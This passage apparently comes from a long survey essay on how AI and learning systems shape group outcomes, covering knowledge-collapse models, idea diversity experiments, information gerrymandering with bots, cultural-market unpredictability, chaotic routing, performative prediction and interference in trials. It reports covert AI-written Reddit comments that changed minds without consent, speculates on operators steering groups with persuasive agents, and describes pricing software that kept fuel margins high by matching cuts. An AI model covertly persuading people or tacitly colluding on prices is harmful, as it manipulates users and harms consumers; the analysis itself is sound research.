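In 2026, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar modeled where such a process could end. In their model, a good decision needs both *general knowledge*, which a community shares, and *context-specific knowledge*, which concerns one person's situation. Each kind makes the other more valuable. A doctor, for example, needs both medical science and the facts about the patient.

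When people work to learn about their own situations, a little of what they learn also adds to the knowledge everyone shares. They don't consider this benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make. AI advice about their situations replaces some of that effort but adds nothing to the shared knowledge.

Much simpler equations than theirs can show the mechanism. Let K be the store of general knowledge, from 0 to 1, let a be the accuracy of the AI's advice, and let e be a person's effort. Suppose that a decision is worth

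K × [a + (1 − a)e] − e²/2,

where the last term is the cost of the effort. The best effort for each person is then e = K(1 − a). It falls as AI improves, and it also falls as the store shrinks, because there is less to build on. Suppose that a tenth of the store goes out of date each year and that effort replenishes it by 0.5e(1 − K). The store stops changing when

K = 1 − 0.2/(1 − a),

or at zero if that number is negative.

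| Accuracy of AI advice (a) | Effort in the long run | General knowledge in the long run | Value of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the long run, moderately accurate AI advice leaves people slightly better off than no advice, but very accurate advice reduces the value of their decisions to zero. A test soon after the AI arrived would miss this. If accuracy jumps from 0.4 to 0.9, the value of a decision first rises from 0.35 to 0.60, because people can still draw on the existing store of shared knowledge. It then falls towards zero as that store runs down.

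Acemoglu and colleagues reach corresponding results in their fuller model. Collapse occurs only if the AI's accuracy passes a threshold and people's effort is sufficiently *elastic*, meaning that they cut it sharply when it brings them less. As accuracy increases, welfare rises and then falls, so the AI that is best for society is less accurate than the most accurate one possible.

### Objections to the model

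*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) accepts that there is an externality, a harm to others that people do not take into account, but not the model's prediction of catastrophe. It objects that the model divides knowledge into two fixed kinds, assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. It adds that people have long raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and that the remedy the model implies would be politically infeasible.

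In the simple equations, the results depend heavily on two of these. If people kept their effort at 0.4 however good the advice became, the store would stay at 0.67 and better AI would only help. If AI advice also added aK/4 to the store, alongside people's effort, then at an accuracy of 0.8 general knowledge would settle at 0.50 instead of vanishing.

The weakest assumption seems to be that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge. AI has already contributed to science, for example by predicting the structures of proteins, and Stack Overflow has launched a trial version of an exchange where AI agents post solutions and check each other's. It is unclear whether such contributions are good enough to keep shared knowledge up to date. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues doubted in 2024 that text written by models could replace human data for training new ones.

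The evidence from question sites is only suggestive about elasticity. It shows that people stop publishing very readily when they have a private alternative, but not that they stop learning, which the model requires. A programmer who solves a problem with an agent may understand it as well as before but have no reason to write it up.

The model offers two remedies. One is to hold AI below its best accuracy, but it would be hard to persuade people to give up better advice today for the sake of a common store of knowledge. The other, which the critique prefers, is to collect and share human knowledge more effectively, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that this always raises welfare. In the simple version of the model, doubling the rate at which effort replenishes the store brings general knowledge back from 0 to 0.50 at an AI accuracy of 0.8. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification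 Dilemma*, looks instead to social norms. He argues that relying on AI can make sense for each person and still lower everyone's standards of evidence, as in a prisoner's dilemma, unless communities and institutions expect people to check what they pass on.

### Better stories that resemble each other

A group can lose knowledge if everyone contributes the same thing, even when nobody contributes less. Doshi and Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked about 300 people to write a very short story. Some worked alone, some could ask a language model for one idea, and others for up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories without knowing how the writers had worked.

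With access to up to five AI ideas, people wrote stories that were rated about 8 percent more novel and about 9 percent more useful, a measure that included whether a publisher might take the story. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer does better with the AI but the stories as a group become less varied.

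### An experiment with the opposite result

Ashkinaze and colleagues got a different result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024). More than 800 people from over 40 countries saw example ideas, then thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. Depending on the condition, none, a small share, or a large share of the examples came from ChatGPT, and the rest came from earlier participants. Each person's answers could become examples for later people in the same condition, so the experiment tracked ideas as they passed from one participant to the next.

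Seeing many AI examples made the collection of ideas more diverse, and the diversity grew faster along the chain, but individual ideas were no more creative. Seeing only a few AI examples had no such effect on diversity. Telling people which examples came from AI made little overall difference.

The studies used different tasks, and an AI's plot for a story may constrain a writer more than one unusual use for a brick constrains someone listing others. They also used different comparison groups, which alone could reverse the result. Doshi and Hauser compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw no ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared them with people who saw other people's ideas, which also make responses more alike.

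To see how this works, picture an idea as a point on a line, and measure a group's diversity by the variance (the average squared distance from the group's mean). Suppose that people's own ideas have a variance of 1, and that anyone who sees an example moves 30 percent of the way towards it. What they produce is then 70 percent their own idea and 30 percent the example, which gives a variance of

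0.7² + 0.3² × (variance of the examples) = 0.49 + 0.09 × (variance of the examples).

| What each person sees | Diversity of the group's ideas |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| A different AI idea, where AI ideas vary as much as people's own | 0.58 |
| A different idea from an earlier participant, after many rounds | 0.54 |
| The same AI idea as everyone else | 0.49 |

The same AI can reduce or increase diversity in the same group, depending on what people would do without it. AI ideas with a variance of 1 reduce diversity from 1.00 to 0.58 if people would otherwise work alone, but raise it from 0.54 to 0.58 if they would otherwise copy from people who have themselves been copying. If the variance of the AI's ideas were below 0.54, they would reduce diversity in both cases.

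This account fits the two results, but they do not prove it. It also does not explain why diversity kept growing faster along the chain, which would not happen in so simple a model. An experiment could test the account by giving the same task to three groups, one shown no examples, one shown human examples and one shown AI examples. A forecast that "AI makes ideas more alike" is incomplete until the forecaster specifies what people would otherwise have looked at. This may vary by field, since novelists may work alone, but advertisers and programmers mostly borrow from each other already.

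### Scientists on the same ground

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier. But with the adoption of AI, the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 percent, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

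These comparisons are between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have adopted it first, so the career advantages probably overstate AI's own effect. The narrowing is harder to explain by who adopted AI first, and the researchers attribute it to AI drawing work towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

Abundant data had the reverse effect on Stack Overflow, where public questions fell on the best-documented topics and the remaining ones shifted towards rare topics. AI's strength on familiar topics concentrated researchers' work there, because that is where they could publish, but it left Stack Overflow users with no need to discuss those topics in public.

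### Who sees whose opinion

Even if people share freely and think differently, what a group concludes depends on who sees what. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues showed this in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019) with a voting game played by 2,520 people. Each player belonged to one of two parties. Players did best if their own party won by a large majority, less well if the other party did, and worst if neither party won by that much. Before the vote, they could see how some other players intended to vote and could change their own intention. A player who expected to lose therefore had a reason to vote for the other party to avoid a deadlock.

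The researchers call an arrangement of who sees whom that favours one party *information gerrymandering*. For example, 18 people, nine for Red and nine for Blue, might be split into three groups of six, where everyone sees only their own group. A party needs 60 percent of the votes to win, and anyone in a clear minority within their group votes with the majority. If each group has three people from each party, nobody switches and the vote is deadlocked at nine each.

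If the same people are rearranged so that two groups have four Reds and two Blues and the third has one Red and five Blues, the four outnumbered Blues switch to Red, the one outnumbered Red switches to Blue, and Red wins by 12 votes to six. Only the grouping has changed, since the parties still start equal in size and each person still sees, and is seen by, five others.

Bots with fixed opinions can do the same. Suppose two bots join the three balanced groups, and these bots always declare for Red, do not vote, and pass for people.

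| Where the two bots go | Red's share of the 18 human votes |
|---|---|
| No bots | 9 |
| Both in one balanced group | 12 |
| One each in two balanced groups | 15 |
| Two Red bots and two Blue bots, one of each in two groups | 9 |

In the rearranged seating, the same two bots would change nothing if they joined the group with five Blues, because Blue would still outnumber Red five to three. So the bots' rule and number alone do not determine their effect.

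Stewart and colleagues derived such effects mathematically, including those of a few well-placed "zealots" who never change their minds, and the experiments confirmed them. They also found gerrymandered patterns in online political discussions before US elections and in records of which legislators sponsor bills together. A party gains when it is the only one to gerrymander, but when both do it, the group tends to lose its ability to agree, as the last row of the table suggests.

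The game is much simpler than real politics. Its players had no attachment to their party beyond the payment, and they learned only how others meant to vote. Real voters have other sources of information and stronger loyalties, both of which would weaken the effect.

### AI accounts among people

Older social media bots have had mostly unwelcome effects. Tsvetkova and colleagues list more misinformation, polarisation and verbal conflict among the consequences on Twitter and Reddit, as well as more activity by human users. Most of these bots were simple. Language models can write posts that readers take for a person's, so they could join discussions where a crude bot would stand out.

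The number of AI-written posts is hard to establish. Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software over about 274,000 Reddit posts and compared 2021–22 with 2024–25. The share of AI-written posts rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. This comparison would miss any increase that was equal in both kinds of community. They found no extra rise in AI-written comments in the advice communities, but that result is weaker because the detectors could barely distinguish human comments from those written by the newer models tested.

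The effect AI accounts can have on individual readers is clearer. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich revealed that they had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in a Reddit community where people invite others to change their minds. According to a draft of their results, these comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human users' comments did. The community's moderators and users objected that nobody had consented, and the researchers decided not to publish.

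Even a reliable version of that figure would describe only individual conversations. The users who changed their minds had asked for counterarguments, and the accounts argued for whatever position each discussion called for. Stewart and colleagues' game suggests that the effect on a group would depend on whether such accounts pushed in one direction and whom they reached. An operator with a few persuasive agents and a map of who reads whom could have far more influence than one with many agents posting at random, and counting AI-written posts would not reveal the difference.

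## Chance, chaos and feedback as limits on prediction

Anyone who knew the rule players followed in the voting game, and which other players each one could see, could work out the winner on paper. Many of the surprises so far came from missing facts of this kind, such as the thresholds in a crowd or an agent's responses to what it remembers. Some uncertainty remains even when a forecaster has these facts. A market can end differently each time it runs, depending on who happens to arrive first. A group that follows an exact rule can be so sensitive to its starting point that no measurement is precise enough to forecast what it will do. People who act on a forecast can also change the outcome it describes.

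### Eight copies of one market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). Most of the 14,341 participants came from a site popular with American teenagers and young adults.

The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent version of the site, which showed only the names of the bands and songs. The others went to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, started with no downloads and drew its visitors from the same pool. The researchers could therefore compare eight histories. Outside an experiment, we see only one, so a hit can look inevitable.

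They measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world, and its unpredictability by the average difference in that share between pairs of worlds. If a song gets 2 percent of downloads in one world, 3 percent in another and 5 percent in a third, the differences are 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, so its unpredictability is 2 points. The market's unpredictability is the average over all 48 songs.

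Some differences between worlds would arise even without social influence, because each world had only about 700 visitors. In the first of two experiments, visitors made about 830 downloads per world, or 17 per song. To estimate these chance differences, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the roughly 1,400 independent visitors into two halves and measured the differences between them, repeating this 1,000 times.

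A song's success varied significantly more between the worlds than between the random halves. Showing download counts also made the market more unequal, with popular songs taking a larger share. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed songs from most to least downloaded instead of scattering them at random over a grid. The two experiments recruited participants from different parts of the site, and the proportion of women rose from 36 to 74 percent, so comparisons between the experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each.

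The website's ranking rule in the second experiment was very simple, and it was the same in all eight worlds. Someone who knew the rule could predict that the market would be more unequal, but not which songs would end up on top.

### Why more people may not help

Leads that arose by chance largely cancelled out in large groups of AI agents playing the naming game, but they do not necessarily cancel out when people arrive one at a time and see what everyone before them chose.

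Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each newcomer picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. This process is called a Pólya urn. Either song's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, whether a hundred people or a million take part, and the first few choices matter just as much in the larger market.

Now suppose that newcomers copy in this way 90 percent of the time and otherwise follow their own taste. All worlds will eventually approach the result that taste alone would produce. But after n people, the remaining gap is on average proportional to

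n^(−0.1),

so it takes about 1,000 times as many people to halve it. A market can therefore be predictable in the very long run and unpredictable for as long as anyone cares about it.

This may reconcile two readings of the experiment. Salganik and colleagues found that their measure of unpredictability stayed fairly stable as visitors accumulated, and inferred that more visitors would not have changed much. Van de Rijt later reanalysed the experiment and found that the worlds were slowly converging on the result reached without social influence.

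Quality limits the effect of chance. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs, judged by the choices of independent visitors, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested these limits by showing some of 12,207 new participants an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs tended to recover.

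### Parties that swap sides

Salganik's method also works for opinions. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. They randomly assigned people to ten worlds. In eight, each person could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement. In the other two, people answered without this information.

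Among people who identified strongly with a party, the gap between the parties averaged about 10 percentage points without the information and 29 points with it. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. For a randomly chosen issue and pair of worlds, the chance that the parties had swapped sides was 49 percent. Someone who saw only one world might still have concluded that the issues touched on deep differences between the parties.

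The first ten responses to an issue in a world predicted fairly well how everyone after them would divide, with a correlation of 0.67. The division in the worlds without influence predicted this less well, with a correlation that the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

Macy and colleagues found no sign that their worlds were converging, and they attribute this to what people saw. The music site displayed exact download counts, so each person who chose an unpopular song made it slightly more attractive to the next. The political survey displayed only which party was ahead, which a few dissenters usually could not change. In a simplified version with one party, suppose that each newcomer joins the leading side 62 percent of the time, which is how often people in the influence worlds agreed with their party's earlier majority. The chance that a lead of k people ever disappears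 is

(0.38/0.62)^k.

A lead of one disappears 61 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for a lead of ten. Whether an early chance lead fades or lasts can therefore depend on whether a website shows the count or only the leader.

These results also imply that a good survey of one world would accurately predict the answers of other people in that world, but could badly mispredict those of an identical population in which different people had spoken first.

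The researchers chose issues on which people had few settled views, so the experiment shows what can happen with new controversies but reveals little about old ones such as abortion. In a second version, Macy and colleagues had people first explain their party's position and predict which party would agree more, which weakened the influence of earlier answers. The worlds without influence then predicted the outcome better than the first ten people did, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.42. So even where nobody can predict which side will win, it may be possible to predict how much chance will matter, and a website's designer can partly control that.

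### The same drivers with four times the traffic

Chance plays no part in the next example. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied a large population of drivers who choose between two roads every day, where the cost of each road is proportional to its traffic. Every driver learns by the same rule, *multiplicative weights*, which makes a choice less likely the more it cost the day before. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road today, and let b be the share at which both roads cost the same, which is the equilibrium. Tomorrow's share is

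x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)exp(a(x − b))).

If the first road is too crowded, x exceeds b, so the exponential term exceeds 1 and the share of drivers on that road falls. The number a, which is roughly the drivers' learning rate multiplied by the total traffic, determines how strongly the population reacts to a given imbalance. The table starts with 20 percent of drivers on the first road and sets b at 70 percent.

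| Day | Share on the first road, a = 5 | Share on the first road, a = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 75% | 99.98% |
| 2 | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 70% | 12% |
| 4 | 70% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 70% | 97% |
| 6 | 70% | 14% |

With a = 5, the drivers find the equilibrium in two days. With a = 20, which could mean the same drivers and four times the traffic, they never do. The reason is that a small gap between x and b is multiplied each day by

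1 − a·b(1 − b).

For a = 5 the multiplier is −0.05, so the gap almost vanishes overnight. For a = 20 it is −3.2, so the drivers overshoot by more each time until there are none left to move. The equilibrium is stable only if a·b(1 − b) is below 2, so for b = 0.7, a must be below about 9.5. A test in light traffic would not reveal the instability, because the learning rule works very well there.

When the two roads are identical (b = 0.5), the population settles into a two-day cycle once a exceeds 8. As a grows, nearly everyone takes the same road one day and the other road the next, much like the AI agents that received no traffic message when choosing between two identical roads. The average travel time approaches the worst possible value, twice that of an even split.

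### Two towns that start almost alike

Chotibut and colleagues prove that when the equilibrium is uneven, enough traffic always makes the system *chaotic*. By this they mean that there are infinitely many starting points, any two of which lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

Two hypothetical towns follow the same rule exactly, with b = 0.7 and a = 16. In one, 20.0 percent of drivers start on the first road, and in the other 20.1 percent. The towns' shares stay within two percentage points of each other for eight days, but on day 17 the first road carries 97 percent of drivers in one town and 26 percent in the other, even though the rule contains no randomness. Measuring the starting share ten times as precisely would probably extend a useful forecast by only about a week.

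But a chaotic system can look regular from some starting points. With a = 20, drivers who start at 20 percent soon settle into a three-day cycle of about 13, 100 and 97 percent, which anyone could forecast after watching for two weeks. A known theorem shows that a rule of this kind with a three-day cycle also has cycles of every other length and is chaotic in the mathematical sense. The theorem guarantees that irregular paths exist, but a real town might not follow one.

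### An exact average that hides the cost

Chotibut and colleagues also prove that the average share on the first road always converges to b, however wildly the daily share swings. This follows from rewriting the drivers' rule in terms of the odds, x/(1 − x):

ln(odds tomorrow) = ln(odds today) − a(x − b).

The share eventually stays within fixed limits that exclude 0 and 1, so the logarithm of the odds cannot rise or fall forever. Its daily changes must therefore average zero in the long run, which requires x − b to average zero too. The three-day cycle of 13, 100 and 97 percent does average 70 percent.

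Someone planning road maintenance could rely on that average. Someone planning for commuters could not, because the cost depends on the swings. Compared with the equilibrium, the average cost is higher by a factor of

1 + (variance of x) / (b(1 − b)).

In the three-day cycle, this makes the average journey about 78 percent more costly, even though average use of each road is exactly the same as at the equilibrium. The guaranteed range is not much help either, because with a = 20 it only ensures that the share eventually stays between about 11 percent and almost 100 percent.

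The stability threshold is the most useful prediction. A designer who knows the learning rate, the traffic and the equilibrium can calculate whether the system will settle, even without knowing what it will do if it doesn't.

How far this applies to real traffic depends on the strong assumptions that all drivers react at the same moment to the delays on both roads, and that they react to absolute delays. Drivers who responded to percentage differences would not become less stable merely because traffic grew. Chotibut and colleagues reply that rescaling the delays would hide the problem, since more drivers do mean longer delays in a real city. They extend their results to many roads, other relationships between traffic and delay, and drivers who differ from one another.

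Gradually slowing the drivers' learning does not reliably solve the problem. The system remains chaotic if traffic grows fast enough to offset the falling learning rate, and even if it doesn't, the drivers may spend an impractically long time in the unstable phase. As evidence that such failures occur outside the theory, the paper cites simulations of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks, in which standard learning algorithms failed to settle and performed worse than a simple greedy rule.

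### Games that can imitate almost anything

Chotibut's two roads are one game. Researchers might hope for a general theory that describes how learners behave in every game, and Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, give a strong reason to doubt that one is possible. They studied *replicator dynamics*, the smooth version of the drivers' rule, in which the probability x_i of each move changes at the rate

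x_i × (payoff of move i − average payoff).

Moves that do better than average become more common, and the others become rarer. The games are also simple, with two players who each choose from a fixed list of moves and a table that gives the payoffs.

Andrade and colleagues prove that such learners can imitate essentially any smooth process. For any such process, margin of error and length of time, there is a payoff table that makes the learners follow the process within that margin for that long. As an example, they exactly reproduce Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, the origin of the phrase "butterfly effect", in a game with 11 moves.

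The learners in that game also do well on a common measure of quality called *regret*, the gap between what a learner earned on average and what it would have earned by always playing the best single move. Under replicator dynamics, regret falls to zero in every game, including this one, where play never settles down. A company could therefore prove that its pricing program has low regret, and so earns well over time, without showing how its prices would move from day to day.

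The theorem rules out a general shortcut for predicting the group's behaviour from the learning rule. It does not show that the games people meet in practice are this complex. Andrade and colleagues start with the process they want and construct payoffs that produce it. The payoff table may need a very large number of moves, and the game imitates the process only from certain starting points. Someone who has a particular game and starting point can still simulate it, at least until small errors grow too large.

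*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) examined how often complexity arises in games that were not designed to produce it, using two-player games with random payoffs. Learning often became chaotic, especially when one player's gain was not simply the other's loss and when the learners had long memories. The study also produced a map that shows, from a few features of the game and the learning rule, whether play is likely to settle. The map can only be a rough guide to real roads or markets, where payoffs are not random, but it shows that people can sometimes tell in advance whether a group's behavior will be predictable.

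### When a forecast changes the outcome

Acting on a prediction can also change the predicted outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative*. Its opening example is a bank that considers a borrower risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose that the bank forecasts the share f of a group of applicants who will default, sets their interest rate accordingly, and then sees a share of

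0.60 + 0.3(f − 0.5)

actually default. If the bank starts with a forecast of 50 percent, 60 percent default. It retrains its model on this result and forecasts 60 percent, but the higher interest rate raises defaults to 63 percent. The next forecast of 63 percent produces 63.9 percent, and the process approaches 64.3 percent. At that point the forecast is exactly right and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. It is a kind of equilibrium between the model and the people it describes.

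The bank could not have found the figure of 0.3 in its old records, however many it had, because nobody in those records was responding to the new model. Knowing the model better wouldn't help either, because the figure describes borrowers rather than the model.

A stable forecast is not always the most accurate one. If the bank forecast 75 percent, 67.5 percent would default. That forecast would be too high, but its average squared error would be 0.225, slightly below the stable forecast's 0.230, because a more lopsided outcome is easier to predict. A bank that judged its model only by this error would have a small incentive to exaggerate the risk, which would cause more defaults. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and the most accurate models are close together when people respond weakly to the forecast and the measure of error meets certain conditions.

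### When retraining settles down

Forecasts of congestion tend to become wrong because drivers act on them. Suppose an app forecasts that a road will be 10 points busier than usual, and so many drivers avoid it that it ends up 5 points quieter than usual. After retraining, the app forecasts that the road will be 5 points quieter, and it ends up 2.5 points busier. The error halves each time, and the app settles on a forecast of ordinary traffic, which is accurate.

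If drivers react more strongly, so that a forecast of 10 points busier makes the road 12 points quieter, the next two results are 14.4 points busier and then 17.3 points quieter. A forecast of ordinary traffic would still come true, so a stable point exists, but each retraining moves the forecast further from it. In other cases there is no stable point. If a road empties whenever the app forecasts that it will be full, and fills whenever the app forecasts that it will be empty, no definite forecast can come true, and a retrained app alternates between the two forever.

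Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for retraining to converge,

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the data or the model change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. When the model is a single number and the error is squared, as in the traffic example, β and γ are equal, so the data must shift by less than one unit for each unit of change in the model. If this condition fails, or if the error function lacks the right shape, there are cases in which retraining never settles. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that even when all the conditions hold, the model only approaches the stable point, so in practice people stop retraining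 once the updates are small enough.

Changing how a forecaster retrains can sometimes make the forecasts settle in more cases. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. Suppose the app for the strongly reacting drivers forecasts the average of the last two results. Starting from 10 points busier, its forecasts become −12, 1.2, 6.5, −4.6, −1.1 and 3.4. The swings gradually die out even though the drivers react as strongly as before.

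These results assume that a given model always produces the same response from people. But people may learn to distrust a forecast, and several companies may be retraining their models at once, each on data affected by the others' models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review by Han, Leibo and colleagues, describes other feedback loops. Recommendations shape the interests that recommender systems later learn from, and people change their behaviour to suit the algorithms that classify them. Han and colleagues consider the resulting social dynamics hard to anticipate, though they expect tools from evolutionary biology and statistical physics to help.

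The strength of the response also depends on how many people receive the forecast. If only 5 percent of the strongly reacting drivers use the app, and the road's response is proportional to their number, a forecast that the road will be 10 points busier makes it only 0.6 points quieter. With a response this small, the forecasts settle almost at once under retraining. The company could run a successful trial, give the app to everyone, and find that the same retraining procedure makes each forecast worse than the last.

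## How collective effects are forecast and tested

The traffic app passed its trial because only 5 percent of drivers were using it, too few to affect traffic much. Companies test many new features this way, on a small random sample of users. To forecast the effects of widespread use, researchers instead randomise whole groups, build simulated societies, fit equations to groups they have observed, ask experts, and run experiments with technology that hardly anyone uses yet.

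### Trials on individuals

A randomised trial compares people who received a treatment with people who did not. The difference shows the effect of treating everyone only if one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes. Statisticians call such effects on others *interference*.

Suppose that two similar flats on a rental website each get ten bookings a month, and the website raises its fee on the first. One guest gives up on the trip and another books the second flat instead, so the first flat gets eight bookings and the second gets eleven. A trial comparing the two flats would show a loss of three bookings. If the website raised the fee on both flats, the second guest would have no reason to switch, and each flat would lose only one booking. The trial exaggerates the loss because the guest who switched lowered the first flat's bookings and raised the second's.

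Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured interference bias on the rental website Airbnb. They grouped listings into clusters of close substitutes, using records of which homes people viewed in the same search. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomly assigned each listing a higher or lower guest fee. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same treatment. By comparing the two designs, they estimated that interference caused 32.6 percent of the effect on bookings measured when fees were assigned listing by listing. They regard this as a lower bound on the bias, because guests can still move between clusters and so even the cluster design probably exaggerates the effect a little.

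### Petrol stations that need a partner

Interference can also hide an effect almost completely. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where software that learns to set prices became widely available in 2017. Stations didn't announce adopting it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how fast it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

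Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, since a head office may encourage adoption for reasons unrelated to conditions at one station. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary of the study that adoption raised the margin, the gap between a station's price and its costs, by about 15 percent on average. The effect was much stronger where stations had competitors, and the 2024 paper reports no increase for local monopolies. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had.

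Suppose that every town has two stations, and that margins rise by 40 percent when both adopt the software but don't change otherwise. A trial gives the software to a random 1 percent of stations. Only one in a hundred of those stations has a rival that also received it, so the trial measures an average gain of 0.4 percent. If half of all stations received it, the measured gain would be 20 percent. The regulator would see the full 40 percent only if every station had the software or the trial assigned it to whole towns.

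The stations' behaviour suggests why adoption by both matters. In markets where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects rivals to match any cut immediately has little to gain from cutting, so prices can stay high without any agreement between the owners.

This explanation is an inference, since nobody outside the companies saw the code and the researchers could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. The estimated size of the effect depends on the details of the analysis. A 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors put the average increase in margins at 9 percent, and at 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted. In both versions, margins did not change when only one of the two stations adopted.

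Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag those that respond to price cuts in this way. The test would have to include rival programs, because a program could look harmless against a competitor that ignored it.

### Randomising whole groups

Assigning whole towns or clusters to a treatment reduces interference, because most people who affect each other then receive the same treatment, but it leaves fewer independent comparisons. The formula for correlated judges applies here too. If 10,000 listings form clusters of 100, and bookings within a cluster have a correlation of 0.05, the trial has about as much information as one with 1,700 independent listings. The colour game had the same limit, since its 4,000 players produced only one result per game.

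Holtz and colleagues faced this limit in another test, in which they changed the prices Airbnb suggested to hosts, who could ignore the suggestions. They estimated that 54 percent of the effect measured by the ordinary trial came from interference, but the estimate was so uncertain that they could not rule out zero. From this test alone, a company could not have told whether its ordinary trials were accurate or badly wrong.

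Researchers also need to know who affects whom before they can draw boundaries between groups. Airbnb could use its search records for this, and a music website can keep its parallel worlds apart. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow have no such boundaries, because a chatbot that draws away some contributors changes the site for all its readers. Researchers studying those sites had to compare them with other sites or use the date a product reached a country. Even a well-designed group trial shows only what happens while it lasts, so it could miss a slow decline like the one in the model of knowledge collapse.

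### Societies made of language models

Unlike trials, simulations do not require an existing technology or groups that researchers can separate. In an *agent-based model*, many simulated people follow rules and respond to each other, and the modeller observes how the whole population behaves. Granovetter's simulated crowds are an early example. Critics have long objected that modellers often invent the rules and can tune them to produce almost any result.

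*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews a newer kind of simulation in which a language model plays each person. The modeller often gives each agent a persona, with details such as age, job and personality, which may come from real data or another AI system. Many agents also have a memory of past events and a planning module for deciding what to do next. The agents talk, post messages or move around in a shared environment. An influential 2023 simulation put such agents in a world like that of the computer game The Sims.

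These agents can hold a conversation and explain themselves, so they look more realistic than characters that follow a few fixed rules. But a population of them may not behave like a population of people, and Larooij and Törnberg found that researchers had seldom tested this well. Of the 35 studies they examined, 12 relied mainly on a judge's opinion of whether the behaviour was convincing. The judge could be the researchers themselves, a paid online worker or another language model. Fourteen looked mainly for a familiar social pattern, such as people conforming to a group, without measuring how closely the pattern matched. Twelve used comparison with data from people as a main test. Some studies used more than one main method, so these counts add up to more than 35.

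Reproducing a familiar pattern is weak evidence for a model because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Two cars that move aside at the same moment may have polite drivers or automatic steering. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) note in *Social Physics* that many combinations of settings in market models reproduce the same well-known facts. They recommend testing a model on data not used to tune it and checking whether it correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

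Comparisons of simulated agents with people have found clear differences. One of the reviewed studies simulated Reddit and gave some comments an initial like or dislike. Later agents tended to follow the first vote, as people do, but more strongly. Using the simulation to estimate how much damage a few fake votes could do would therefore produce an overestimate.

The comparison is less favorable in the two-road game, where a warning made AI agents crowd onto one road but did no harm when given to people. A planner using the agents as stand-ins for commuters would have withdrawn the warning unnecessarily.

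Lack of variety among simulated people may be part of the problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites critical reviews which found that they drift towards an "average persona". In Granovetter's crowds, changing the spread of thresholds can change the outcome even if the average stays the same, so a simulation can describe the average person perfectly and still fail to predict what the group does.

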